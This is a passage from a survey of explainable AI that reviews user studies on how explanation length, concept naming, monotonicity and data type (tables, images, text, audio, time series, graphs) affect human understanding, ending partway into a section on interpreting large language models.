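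Rare cases are also difficult to explain with examples, because the nearest neighbour may be very unlike the case at hand. The explanation should therefore show how far away the neighbour is. In the numerical example, the nearest neighbour of 20 is 10, which belongs to a different cluster. Prototypes don't help either, because they are chosen to represent common cases. A criticism can show that unusual cases exist, but it doesn't show how the model handles them. For a patient with a rare disease, a counterfactual or a feature attribution may be more informative than the closest match in the records.

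Even a good match needs checking. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a review of AI for tissue analysis by Innani, You and colleagues (2026), separates two questions that are easy to confuse when an example is convincing: whether an explanation fits what pathologists know about the disease, and whether the highlighted tissue affected the model's prediction. A pathologist can judge the first by looking, but the second requires an experiment, such as covering the matched tissue and running the model again. If the prediction stays the same, the match may be medically sensible without being the reason for the diagnosis.

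## How much explanation can a reader take in?

An explanation can be faithful and still contain more than its reader can use. A refused borrower can follow the loan model's three features, but nobody can keep the child-welfare model's 400 features in mind at once. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller argued that people can hold about seven items in working memory. An item can be a whole group if the reader already knows it. The letters CIAFBINSA, for example, are hard to remember until someone points out that they are CIA, FBI and NSA run together. This suggests that naming the combinations that recur in a long explanation, as in the "poor payment history" example, could make it easier to follow, but researchers who tested the idea found the opposite.

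### Rules about aliens

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote sets of if-then rules by hand to resemble the output of a learning system. The rules described which foods or medicines suited various aliens, so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. Each question introduced a new alien and gave three observations about it.

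Participants did three tasks. In simulation, they used the rules to choose a suitable food or drug. In verification, they checked whether a recommendation agreed with the rules. In the counterfactual task, they decided whether changing one observation would change the verdict on the recommendation.

The team ran six experiments, testing three kinds of complexity in both the food and the medical setting. They recruited 900 crowd workers, of whom 367 met the inclusion criteria, mainly by passing a round of practice questions. The table shows the estimated effect of each change on how long participants took to answer correctly.

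| Change to the rules | Range tested | Extra time | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 2 to 10 lines | About 1 second | In one setting |
| One more term in each line's conclusion | 2 or 5 terms | About 2 seconds | In one setting |
| One more concept | 1 to 5 concepts | About 6 seconds | In both settings |
| Defining concepts by name instead of writing them out | Named or unnamed | 13 seconds in one setting, 8 in the other | In both settings |
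| One more repetition of the input terms | 2 to 5 appearances | 1 to 2 seconds | In neither |

None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they think people stayed accurate by taking longer. In pilot studies, asking for quick answers or setting a time limit greatly reduced accuracy. Counterfactual questions took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, and participants got more of them wrong.

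Lines and concepts aren't quite comparable, because participants could skim past an irrelevant line, but the researchers designed the questions so that every concept was needed for the answer. Some of the 6 seconds may therefore be time that any necessary extra reasoning step would add.

### Why named concepts took longer

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier version of the study that used only verification, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues predicted that naming a concept would save time. One of their rule sets defined "windy" as "checking the news or coughing" and then used "windy" in a later rule. A participant who read that an alien was coughing had to find the definition, remember the new word and look for the rule that used it. If the later rule had contained "checking the news or coughing" instead, the participant would have needed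 only that line.

In both versions of the study, people answered faster with the longer lines. Lage and colleagues suggest that named concepts may have made the rules harder to scan, or that people prefer to work out an answer from a single line. The extra lines can't account for much of the delay. The rule sets had three concepts on average, so naming them added about three lines, or 3 seconds at the rate in the table.

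The design also made the names unlikely to help. "Windy" is a misleading name for coughing, and because every question had a new alien, nobody could learn a definition once and use it for the rest of the session. Suppose that learning a name takes 10 seconds and saves 1 second at each use. An applicant who reads one refusal letter would lose time, but a loan officer would make up the 10 seconds after ten cases. A professional who already knows the term would save time from the first use.

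Other work supports this reading. Muggleton and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, found that how well people understood logic programs depended on the programs' complexity and on whether they contained anonymous symbols. Lage and colleagues also cite a study in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made simulation faster. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) proposes two conditions for a learned rule to help people. Learning the rule must not require searching through more possibilities than working memory can hold, and applying it must take less mental effort than solving the problem without it. The alien concepts probably failed the second condition. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) reports that in simple games, explanations that did not meet these conditions made people's understanding worse.

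### How the cost grows with size

Lage and colleagues' participants had to apply concepts, but with image explanations people first have to recognise the concepts in the image. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) gave crowd workers photos with lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and asked them to mark those present. The explanation used their answers to calculate scores for four classes, and the workers then guessed which class the model had chosen. Another group saw ten example images for each class instead of a concept list.

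| Explanation | Median time per photo | Concepts recognised when present | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

Each additional concept took participants a little over a second, far less than in the alien experiments, because they only had to tick a box. The extra concepts did not help them predict the model. The paper recommends using fewer than 32 concepts, but on these figures 8 would work as well for this task, and examples would work nearly as well in less time.

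A simple count also misses the work each unit requires. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, counted the operations a model performs, such as comparisons and multiplications, and asked people to carry them out. Of the 930 participants in the analysis, 77% got the right output for a decision tree, 64% for a logistic regression (a weighted sum that the model turns into a probability) and 60% for a small neural network, compared with 50% expected from guessing. For every type of model, people took longer when there were more operations, and some spent over half an hour on the network. When an input changed slightly, 54% correctly predicted the network's new output, which is not significantly better than guessing.

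Decision trees were the only model type for which accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations increased. In the alien experiments, by contrast, no kind of complexity significantly reduced accuracy. One possible reason is that Lage and colleagues kept only participants who had passed the practice questions, while Slack and colleagues required only a basic addition check and a statement from participants that they had tried.

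The structure of an explanation also affects how well people remember it. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, taught 340 people to predict a model's output from a decision tree, a list of weights, or a mixture of the two. Increasing the number of weights from three to six, or the depth of the tree from two levels to three, made no significant difference. But people who learned from trees scored much higher with the tree in front of them than from memory (78.7% against 63.9% on one data set, and 74.8% against 63.9% on the other). People who learned from weights did about as well without them. Another 300 people had failed the comprehension check, so even these small explanations were too hard for many.

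### Removing detail and grouping it

If length burdens the reader, a designer can cut details or merge them. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, tested both methods and measured understanding separately from effort. For example, a flower might have a scent if its leaves are spiky, its head is larger than its leaves and it grows in water or mud. If every flower under consideration has spiky leaves, the designer can leave that condition out. The designer can also merge "grows in water" and "grows in mud" into the single condition "grows in water or mud".

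Ninety-nine people learned rules about flowers, mushrooms and cacti from two explained examples of each, then classified six new cases without explanations. Some saw full explanations, and others saw versions with details removed, details grouped, or both. Accuracy on the new cases measured understanding, and answer time measured effort.

Grouping improved accuracy, with or without removal. Removal alone had no significant effect on accuracy or time. People who saw explanations with both changes answered faster than those who saw full explanations or explanations that were only grouped. Saribatur and colleagues conclude that grouping helps understanding and removal reduces effort. The evidence for the second conclusion comes from the combined version. The groups were small and unequal (15 to 44 people), and the overall effect on accuracy was only just significant (p = 0.049).

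The grouped condition "water or mud" had no name of its own, nor did the written-out concepts that people used faster in the alien experiments. Both results suggest that a designer can combine details without inventing a term. Neither change made participants significantly more confident, so asking them how confident they felt would have missed the improvement.

Removing details from an explanation has a risk that this test could not reveal, because a detail is irrelevant only for a particular set of cases. If every applicant in a bank's records has a job, an explanation can omit employment and still give the same decision for every applicant in those records. A reader would then not know how the model treats an unemployed applicant.

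### Clear models can hide mistakes

Even a short explanation that people understand may not help them notice errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 laypeople estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. The model used two or eight features, and participants saw either its weights or only its output. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat and the same predicted prices, so only the presentation of the model varied.

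In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the clear two-feature model guessed its predictions best, while those who saw the clear eight-feature model did worse than people who saw no weights, and worst overall. But on ordinary flats, people with the clear two-feature model followed its prices no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box, although following the model would have improved their estimates.

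The researchers also included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so the second and third bathrooms raised its estimate by $700,000. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. This difference disappeared in the third experiment, in which participants priced every flat before learning that there was a model, and returned in the fourth, which didn't include that step. But participants who were warned that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual moved further from the model's price, and the difference between the clear model and the black box was no longer significant.

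Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the problem to information overload. That fits the poor results for the clear eight-feature model, but the fourth experiment used only two-feature models, and two weights are hardly too many to remember. The visible calculation may instead have drawn attention to bathrooms and floor area, the two features in it, and away from the number of bedrooms. The warning would help in either case, so the experiment doesn't show which account is right.

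### Monotone relations

*Interpretable Set Functions* (2018) argues that a monotone relation, which never reverses direction, lets users know something definite about even a very complex model. For example, they can know that a better customer review will never lower a product's predicted sales. *MonoNet* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2019) goes further, arguing that monotonicity lets people reason about one feature's effect independently of the others.

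The loan model shows that this is true of an effect's direction but not its size. High debt never lowers an applicant's score, but how much it raises the score depends on whether the applicant owns a home.

Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, measured how much effort people feel that reversals cost them. They studied generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature. Fifty-seven people rated the mental effort of reading such curves from 1 to 9. The number of kinks, or points where a curve changes direction, explained 86.4% of the variation in the curves' average ratings, according to the formula

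$$\text{effort} = 1.724 + 1.377\,\ln(1 + \text{kinks})$$

A monotone curve never reverses direction, so it has no kinks and its predicted effort is 1.7. One kink raises this to 2.7, six to 4.4 and fifty to 7.1, so the first few kinks each add more effort than later ones. The formula gives a rising straight line and an irregular rising staircase the same score, although the staircase may be harder to read. Participants saw one curve at a time without labels, and they reported effort, not understanding. However, a preliminary analysis found that people made more errors reading values from curves with higher predicted effort.

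Forcing curves to be monotone can reduce accuracy. In *Distilling Interpretable Models into Human-Readable Code* (2021), monotone versions matched unrestricted ones on one data set and were less accurate on three. The paper argues that a monotone model may still be preferable when the meaning of a feature calls for it. A lender, for example, would not want a borrower's rating to worsen just because more time had passed since their last missed payment. For blood pressure, a monotone curve would be easier to read but wrong, because both very low and very high values are dangerous. *Incremental XAI* (2024) warns that oversimplified explanations also erode trust.

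### Uncertainty

Showing uncertainty gives the reader more to take in but can change the decision. If the bank approves an applicant who scored 39, one point below the threshold for refusal, the score alone makes the decision look certain. A range of 34 to 44 would show that the case could go either way, but the loan officer would have to understand what the range covers and decide how to act on it.

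Newen and colleagues' experiment could not isolate the effect of showing uncertainty on a map. A simpler approach may be to warn people which feature of a case makes the prediction doubtful, as in the flat-price experiment. People there did not have to interpret a range, and their estimates improved. In practice, nobody will have marked the unusual cases in advance, so Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect them.

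### Seconds at the bedside, days in an audit

A nurse who has 20 seconds to respond to an alert has no time to learn new terms. At the rate measured in the alien experiments, increasing the number of unfamiliar concepts from one to five would add about 24 seconds. Familiar clinical terms might take much less time, but the experiments used laypeople and can't show how much less. A bedside explanation should therefore use a few terms that the nurse already knows and write out any unfamiliar combination of them wherever it applies. If the nurse needs to know what would change the recommendation, the software should display that directly, because people are slow and error-prone when they work out counterfactuals themselves. A rule should stay on the screen, since people apply rules less well from memory.

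Extra detail can also do harm in clinical settings. Lage and colleagues cite a study of clinical decision support by Bussone and colleagues, in which overly detailed explanations increased trust but led people to rely on the system too much. Short explanations, or none, avoided this but reduced trust. When a clinician has only a few seconds, a warning that the patient is unusual may help more than further reasons for the prediction. If there is time, asking clinicians for their own judgement before they see the model's might also help them catch errors.

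An auditor with several days can take in a longer explanation and may need one. Lage and colleagues cite a study of a recommendation system in which completeness was important for building an accurate picture of how the system worked. The auditor can learn a defined concept once and use it in hundreds of cases, so named concepts, which slowed people down in the alien experiments, could save time. The auditor also needs access to the details that a shorter explanation leaves out, because a model may treat future applicants differently from those in the records.

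Even someone who spends an afternoon studying a model's weights may overlook a feature that the model ignores, as people did with the one-bedroom flat. An auditor should therefore judge a sample of unusual cases before seeing the model's predictions, and use software to calculate the outputs of a large network instead of working through it by hand.

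## Why should the form of an explanation fit the type of data?

How quickly people can use an explanation depends on the type of data as well as the explanation's length. A radiologist can check a highlighted spot on a scan at a glance, but few people could say what is unusual about a highlighted half-second of engine vibration. Most explanations copy the format of the data. *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020) gives heatmaps for images, highlighted words for text and rules for tables as typical examples. An explanation in the same format as the data is easy to display, but its parts may mean nothing to the reader.

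Three questions about the data help a designer to see when this will happen:

- Does one raw unit mean anything alone? A number of late payments does, but the brightness of one pixel doesn't. If single units mean nothing, the explanation needs larger ones.
- Can the intended reader judge the input by eye or ear? If so, it may be enough to point to the right place or show a similar case. If not, the explanation has to state what the model found there.
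- Do neighbouring units carry the same information? If so, scores for single units can be badly wrong.

To reproduce the last problem, suppose a fire alarm's output is the highest of three consecutive temperature readings, and all three are 90 degrees. Deleting any one of them leaves the output at 90, so a method that deletes readings one at a time gives each an importance of zero. Deleting all three shows that the output depends on them entirely.

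These questions are inferred from separate studies of each kind of data, none of which tested them as a set. The table gives rough answers.

| Data | Does one unit mean anything alone? | Can the reader judge the input? | Do neighbours carry the same information? | Units that make sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | Usually | Rarely | No, column order is arbitrary | Named columns, or groups of related ones |
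| Images | No | Usually, though scans need an expert | Mostly | Patches, parts of objects, concepts, whole examples |
| Text | Often, but context can reverse it | Yes | No, but they change each other's meaning | Phrases |
| Audio | No | By ear | Mostly | Audible segments, frequencies |
| Time series | Rarely | Depends on the signal and the reader's training | Mostly | Segments with a recognisable shape, frequencies |
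| Graphs | Partly | Only when the graph is small | Depends on the graph | Small groups of linked items, sentences |

### Tables

A table column such as income already has a meaning, so rules, feature attributions and counterfactuals can refer to it directly. But nobody can check a prediction by looking at a row of numbers, so Ziadeh and Knoche expect global explanations to help more with tables. Methods that vary one column at a time can also give misleading results when columns anywhere in the table are correlated, as partial dependence did with debt and home ownership.

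People also learn more easily from some features than from others. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), participants predicted a system's decisions more accurately when the features were categories than when they were continuous numbers. With practice they got much better at using the categories but hardly improved with the numbers, whichever type of explanation they saw. A designer could therefore present a continuous feature as a few ranges, but that would hide any differences within a range, as the age groups did in child-welfare screening.

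### Images

A single pixel means nothing to a viewer, and its neighbours are usually almost the same colour. LIME therefore removes whole patches, but the older and more common methods use gradients, which measure how a small change in one number would affect another.

A gradient saliency map, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman introduced for image networks, gives each pixel a score. If *y* is the network's score for a class such as "zebra" and $x_{ijc}$ is the brightness of colour channel *c* at position (*i*, *j*), then

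$$S_{ij} = \max_c \left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_{ijc}}\right|$$

If the gradients for red, green and blue at one pixel are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1, the pixel's saliency is 0.5, the largest absolute value. The map therefore doesn't show that more green would make "zebra" less likely.

A gradient also measures sensitivity, which can differ from contribution. Suppose a score equals a feature *x* until *x* reaches 1, then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although the score would fall to 0 if *x* were 0. Integrated Gradients avoids this problem by averaging the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one and multiplying by the change in the feature's value. Here the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the result is 0.5 × 2 = 1, the feature's full contribution.

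Grad-CAM produces smoother heatmaps by working with larger regions:

1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps from its last convolutional layer. Each map $A^k$ is a small grid that records where one learned pattern occurs.
2. Calculate how much the class score would change with a small change at each position of a map, and average the results to get the map's weight, $\alpha_k$.
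3. Multiply every map by its weight and add them up.
4. Set negative totals to zero and enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

If each map has *Z* positions, then

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{heatmap}_{ij} = \max\!\left(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\right)$$

Suppose a network has two maps, each a 2 × 2 grid. The first responds to stripes, with a value of 4 in the top left corner and 0 elsewhere. The second responds to grass, with a value of 3 in both bottom corners and 0 elsewhere. For the class "zebra", their weights are 0.5 and −0.2. The top left corner gets 0.5 × 4 = 2. The bottom corners each get −0.2 × 3 = −0.6, which is replaced with 0 because it is negative. The heatmap therefore highlights only the top left corner.

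The result would be the same if the first map responded to black-and-white colouring instead of stripes. Grad-CAM adds the maps together, so the heatmap shows where the network found a pattern but not which pattern it found. A viewer who sees a highlighted zebra will probably guess the reason, and may guess wrong. The grid is also coarse. If it has 7 × 7 positions and the image is 224 pixels wide, each position covers 32 × 32 pixels. When a photo contains several similar objects, Grad-CAM often highlights only one.

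People's preferences among image explanations may partly reflect which features they expect to see. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes a survey in which 148 people chose the best explanations for photos of well-known animals. ProtoPNet received 1,045 points, the concept-discovery method ACE received 763, and RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records the effect, received 643. ProtoPNet did best on zebras, pandas and tigers, and ACE did best on bison. Participants also listed the features they considered important for each animal, and their choices correlated with some of these features, such as an elephant's trunk or a tiger's stripes. An explanation that correctly showed a classifier relying on the background would have scored badly in this survey.

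For tissue slides in pathology, Innani and colleagues recommend choosing an explanation method by the question it has to answer. A heatmap can show that a model is responding to a pen mark instead of a tumour. To test whether part of a slide affects the prediction, they advise blurring it or filling it with neighbouring tissue rather than blacking it out, because a black square is unlike anything the model has seen. To find out why the model responded, they suggest using similar past cases or concepts that pathologists already use, such as gland structure. For borderline slides, they suggest looking for the smallest change that would reverse the prediction.

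They also recommend reporting at least one gradient method and one method that alters the image, and describing any disagreement between them. Their advice comes from a review of more than 100 studies. Few of those studies combined tests of whether the highlighted tissue affected the prediction, whether the concepts were valid and whether explanations held up across hospitals. Researchers mostly judged heatmaps by looking at them. The recommendations are sensible, but pathologists have yet to show that following them improves diagnosis.

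### Text

Highlighting words can explain a text classifier's decision in terms readers can check, but a neighbouring word can reverse the meaning of a highlighted one. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) gives the example of a review of kitchen tongs that a classifier judged narrowly positive. LIME's evidence for this was "comfortably", "wanted" and "helps", but the reviewer had written that the handles "didn't fit comfortably" and that the tongs were "not what I wanted". A method that selects phrases chose "comfortably in my hand", which still left out "didn't fit".

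Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni compared nine explanation methods, two of which picked words or phrases at random. 367 crowd workers judged product reviews, and 121 people with scientific training judged abstracts in computer science, mathematics and physics. In one task, participants saw only the three strongest pieces of evidence and guessed the class. Confident guesses scored 1 if they matched the model's prediction and −1 if they didn't.

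LIME did best, with averages of 0.69 on reviews and 0.70 on abstracts. It still scored 0.64 on both when the model was wrong, because its words led people to the same wrong class. LIME is therefore informative about what the model predicts, but it is a poor way to tell when the prediction is wrong.

Phrases helped some of the other methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a network's output back through its layers and divides it among the inputs, scored 0.26 on abstracts with single words and 0.44 with phrases of two to four words. Even random phrases scored 0.29. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni therefore recommend showing LRP's words in context.

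In another task, people saw highlights from a good classifier and a bad one and had to pick the better one. On product reviews, no method did significantly better than random highlighting. Highlighted words can therefore make a prediction look reasonable without helping readers notice a poor model.

### Audio and time series

A second of recorded speech contains thousands of measurements of air pressure, none of which means anything alone. Most people can judge a recording by ear but not from a picture of its waveform. In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) therefore turned each audio explanation into a video in which a bar moved along the waveform as the sound played. Some of the explanation heatmaps highlighted stretches without speech.

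A pattern may also be clearer as a set of frequencies than as a sequence of moments. In *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification*, Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues (2026) trained a network to tell male from female speakers saying the word "nine". They explained its classification of one male and one female recording with DFT-LRP, which combines LRP with a Fourier transform, a calculation that rewrites a signal as a sum of waves of different frequencies. The important points were scattered over the peaks of the waveform, but on the frequency chart they clustered in the usual range for the speaker's sex, about 90 to 155 hertz for men and 165 to 255 for women. The chart is useful to a reader who knows these ranges, but two recordings can't show how often it works.

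Many time series are harder to read than speech because nobody can listen to them. Heart traces are one exception, since cardiologists recognise diseases by the shape of the line. The useful unit for explaining time series is a segment. *SigTime* (2025) recommends shapelets, short stretches of a series that distinguish one class from another, such as a sharp drop followed by a rise. *INSHAPE* (2026) argues that continuous segments are easier to inspect and compare than scattered moments. The segments it found in heart traces matched the main spike of the heartbeat, which supports their medical relevance but doesn't show that people understand them better.

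In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested heatmaps on 200 people who had no expertise to rely on. The researchers generated irregular lines and added a peak to those in class A and a valley to those in class B. The lines had other peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the heatmap to find the one that determined the class. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 new lines. Different groups saw heatmaps that overlapped the added peak or valley by different amounts.

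| Overlap with the true location | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Even with perfect heatmaps, some participants did very well while others stayed near the 50% expected from guessing, and only 14 of 51 could name the pattern that separated the classes. The heatmap showed them where to look but not whether to look for a peak, a trend or something else. A caption such as "peak here" would have supplied this information, though Baer and colleagues didn't test one. They used no real model, which let them control exactly how accurate each heatmap was.

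Time series are also harder to explain when they have several channels. A standard heart recording has twelve, and doctors recognise a fault called right bundle branch block from characteristic shapes in more than one of them. A heatmap can highlight each shape but can't show that the model relied on the combination. Peter and colleagues found that gradient methods in general can't explain such links between channels. Methods that alter the input can, but they need more computation.

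The choice of software can matter as much as the choice of method. Peter and colleagues ran Integrated Gradients with the same settings in two packages on 443 heart traces. The packages' rankings of important moments had an average correlation of −0.14. In the example they show, only one package highlighted the M-shaped pattern that doctors look for. Four other methods gave identical results in both packages, so the mismatch may be an isolated fault. Even so, researchers who publish an explanation should name the software they used.

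Peter and colleagues recommend methods designed for time series, with frequency explanations where they suit the pattern, but few such methods are available. Of the 51 methods in the six packages they reviewed, 16 were explicitly built for time series and one can explain frequencies. Frequency explanations can also be hard to read. *Time is Not Enough* (2024) asked users to rank time-based and frequency-based explanations, but left out two data sets because their important features were too difficult to distinguish.

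Counterfactuals have a similar problem, because the reader has to compare two unfamiliar lines. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026) suggests highlighting or describing the part that changed, and notes that most research so far has been about algorithms rather than users.

### Data that keep changing

An explanation can go out of date when the model changes. In the loan model, the refused applicant could have got the loan with one late payment instead of three. Suppose the bank retrains the model on new data, and each late payment now adds 10 points instead of 5. The same applicant with one late payment would score 40, and the bank would still refuse the loan.

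Such a change in the pattern behind the data is called concept drift. Stefanowski recommends using explanations to track it. One approach selects prototypes before and after a suspected drift, then measures how far the prototypes have moved and how many cases now belong to a different prototype. In experiments on artificial and real data streams, these measures helped detect drift. Another approach finds the change that would reverse the decision for each group of similar cases and compares the direction of that change over time.

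Comparing only the direction of counterfactual changes can miss an important difference in their size. The refused applicant used to need two fewer late payments and now needs three fewer, but a comparison of directions would find no difference because both changes are reductions. Stefanowski suggests combining the counterfactuals with checks on the data and on the model's accuracy. The evidence covers how to detect and describe drift, but not how best to tell an applicant that last year's explanation no longer applies.

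### Graphs

A graph is a set of items, called nodes, and the links between them, such as bank accounts and the transfers between them. An account's balance can be understood on its own, but a fraud model may depend on where the account sends money. *GraphXAIN* (2024) describes the standard explanation, produced by a method called GNNExplainer, as a small part of the graph together with scores for the features.

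An explanation method can be good at finding features but bad at finding links. *Measuring What Matters* scored the pertinence of selected features and links separately. For classifying nodes, GNNExplainer scored 0.90 on features and 0.54 on links, while Deconvolution scored 0.58 and 0.84. A single overall score would hide this difference. If the links are transfers, an investigator who needs to know which ones looked suspicious should choose a method by its link score.

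Large graphs are also hard to read. *GnnXemplar* (2025) showed 60 people the same explanations as text and as a picture of part of the graph. They preferred the text in 200 of 300 comparisons. For one question, the researchers chose a small, simple picture, and the preference was not statistically significant. This fits the idea that a picture works if the reader can take it in, although the study measured preference rather than understanding, and only one question used a simple picture.

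### What people prefer across types of data

In the best-known comparison across data types, Jeyakumar and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge explanations of four neural networks, which classified small photos, the sentiment of tweets, spoken keywords and heartbeats. For each question, participants saw an input, the network's prediction and two explanations, and chose the better one. After removing people who answered too fast or failed check questions, the researchers had 4,970 choices from 455 participants.

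They compared six methods. LIME, saliency maps and SHAP, which they drew as highlighting on the input, have already appeared. Grad-CAM++ refines Grad-CAM to better handle several objects in one image. Anchor looks for a few words or patches that are enough to keep the prediction the same. ExMatchina shows the training examples nearest to the input, measured by activations in the network's last convolutional layer. The table shows how often participants chose each method when it was one of the two offered.

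| Method | Images | Text | Audio | Heart traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples (ExMatchina) | 89.6% | 43.7% | 70.9% | 84.8% |
| LIME | 47.7% | 70.4% | – | – |
| Anchor | 38.9% | 25.8% | – | – |
| SHAP | 33.7% | 59.9% | 34.7% | 32.8% |
| Saliency maps | 39.4% | – | 46.1% | 40.4% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50.8% | – | 48.1% | 42.0% |

The margins of error are at most 5.3 points, so examples clearly won for images, audio and heart traces, and LIME clearly won for text. The three questions suggest why. Viewers can compare two whole photos or waveforms even if they can't interpret a highlighted part. Highlighting suits text better because words already have meanings. Jeyakumar and colleagues also note that the nearest tweets sometimes seemed unrelated to the input.

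But participants only said which explanation they liked better, and didn't have to predict the network's output or find its mistakes. Jeyakumar and colleagues point out that a heatmap might highlight the sky to explain the label "airplane", when people expect to see the plane. If the network did rely on the sky, participants who rejected that heatmap were rejecting the more faithful explanation. The researchers didn't expect laypeople to judge heart traces, so their check question for these supplied the true label. Participants could see that two traces had similar shapes without knowing whether the similarity mattered medically, so a cardiologist might have chosen differently.

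The percentages also depend on which methods were compared. Jeyakumar and colleagues didn't include LIME or Anchor for audio or heart traces, because adapting them was difficult and a poor version would have been unfair. For the same reason, they didn't include saliency maps or Grad-CAM++ for text. Examples were therefore compared with five other methods for images but only three for audio, so the fall from 89.6% to 70.9% doesn't prove that examples suit audio less well. LIME's success with text also doesn't show how it would have done with audio.

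The study left out tables on the grounds that people usually model them with linear models or decision trees, so it offers no guidance on models that use tables, such as those for credit or child welfare. Even for images, people's preferences may not show which explanations are useful, though in a 2021 study by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, people given nearest neighbours did at least as well as those given heatmaps. The NeurIPS meta-review of *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020) recommended publishing it as a first step, but one reviewer objected that evaluating explanations is an ill-posed problem.

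### Later comparisons

Newer work has not repeated this comparison with a measure of understanding. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) added explanations written by a language model to charts and heatmaps, and asked people how well they felt they understood. Their ratings rose most for an image (0.53 points), followed by tables (0.35) and a text (0.19), but the differences were not statistically significant. The study used only one image and one text, so an unusually easy or hard case could have produced the pattern.

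Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, compared faithfulness instead, without human participants. They built artificial data in which they could remove a component cleanly and measure its effect on the output. They then scored each method by how closely its importance values matched the measured effects, with 1 for a perfect match. These are the results for six of the nine methods.

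| Method | Black-and-white images | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | – | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.78 |

KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, failed almost completely on time series. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest this is because it treated every moment as an independent feature. RISE, which hides whole stretches of the series at once, did best.

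The ranking also depends on the measure. On images, LIME had the lowest score in the table, but it scored 0.93 on a test of separating important from unimportant regions. The plain gradient scored 0.50 on that test, no better than chance. LIME's patches followed the outline of the object and so excluded the background, but they often highlighted the wrong part of the object.

This table alone is not enough to choose a method. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used a different model for each type of data, so the type of model may account for some of the differences. Their tabular data had just three numerical columns, which is weak evidence about a credit file with many categorical columns. An earlier test on time series found the opposite order. *Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification* (Delaney et al., 2020) reports that LIME did poorly on every data set, while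 SHAP was more robust.

User studies are also unevenly spread across data types. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) counted 35 that used tables and 27 that used images, but only 12 that used time series, 7 graphs, 4 text and 1 audio. A hospital that wants to explain a model of heart or lung sounds will find almost no user studies to guide it.

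## How do these categories apply to large language models?

A large language model is a neural network that reads a text and predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, and it writes an answer by repeating this step. Researchers designed most of the explanations discussed so far for models that turn a fixed set of inputs into one score or label. A language model's prompt can be almost any length, its answer can run to pages, and the quantities it computes in between have no names. Each category of explanation still has a counterpart for language models, but some fit poorly.

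| Category | Counterpart in a language model | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Raw feature | A token in the prompt | A prompt may contain thousands |
| Raw internal unit | A neuron | Nobody gave it a meaning |
| Derived feature | A pattern that a sparse autoencoder finds | It belongs to a second model that approximates the first |
| Prototype | A text that strongly activates a neuron or pattern | It may not show how the unit affects the output |
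| Local explanation | An attribution graph for one prompt, or the model's written reasoning | Either can leave out part of the cause |
| Global explanation | A dictionary of features, or a claim about a circuit on all inputs | Nobody can test every input |

### Tokens and neurons

LIME and similar methods can score the words of a prompt, but a score doesn't show what the model made of a word. For that, researchers look inside the network. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream, and every layer reads this list and adds to it. Many of the additions come from neurons. Neuron *i* calculates a single number, its activation $a_i$, and adds that number times a fixed vector $w_i$:

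$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \sum_i a_i w_i$$

A neuron with a negative activation adds the opposite of its vector, so some researchers describe its positive and negative "poles" separately.

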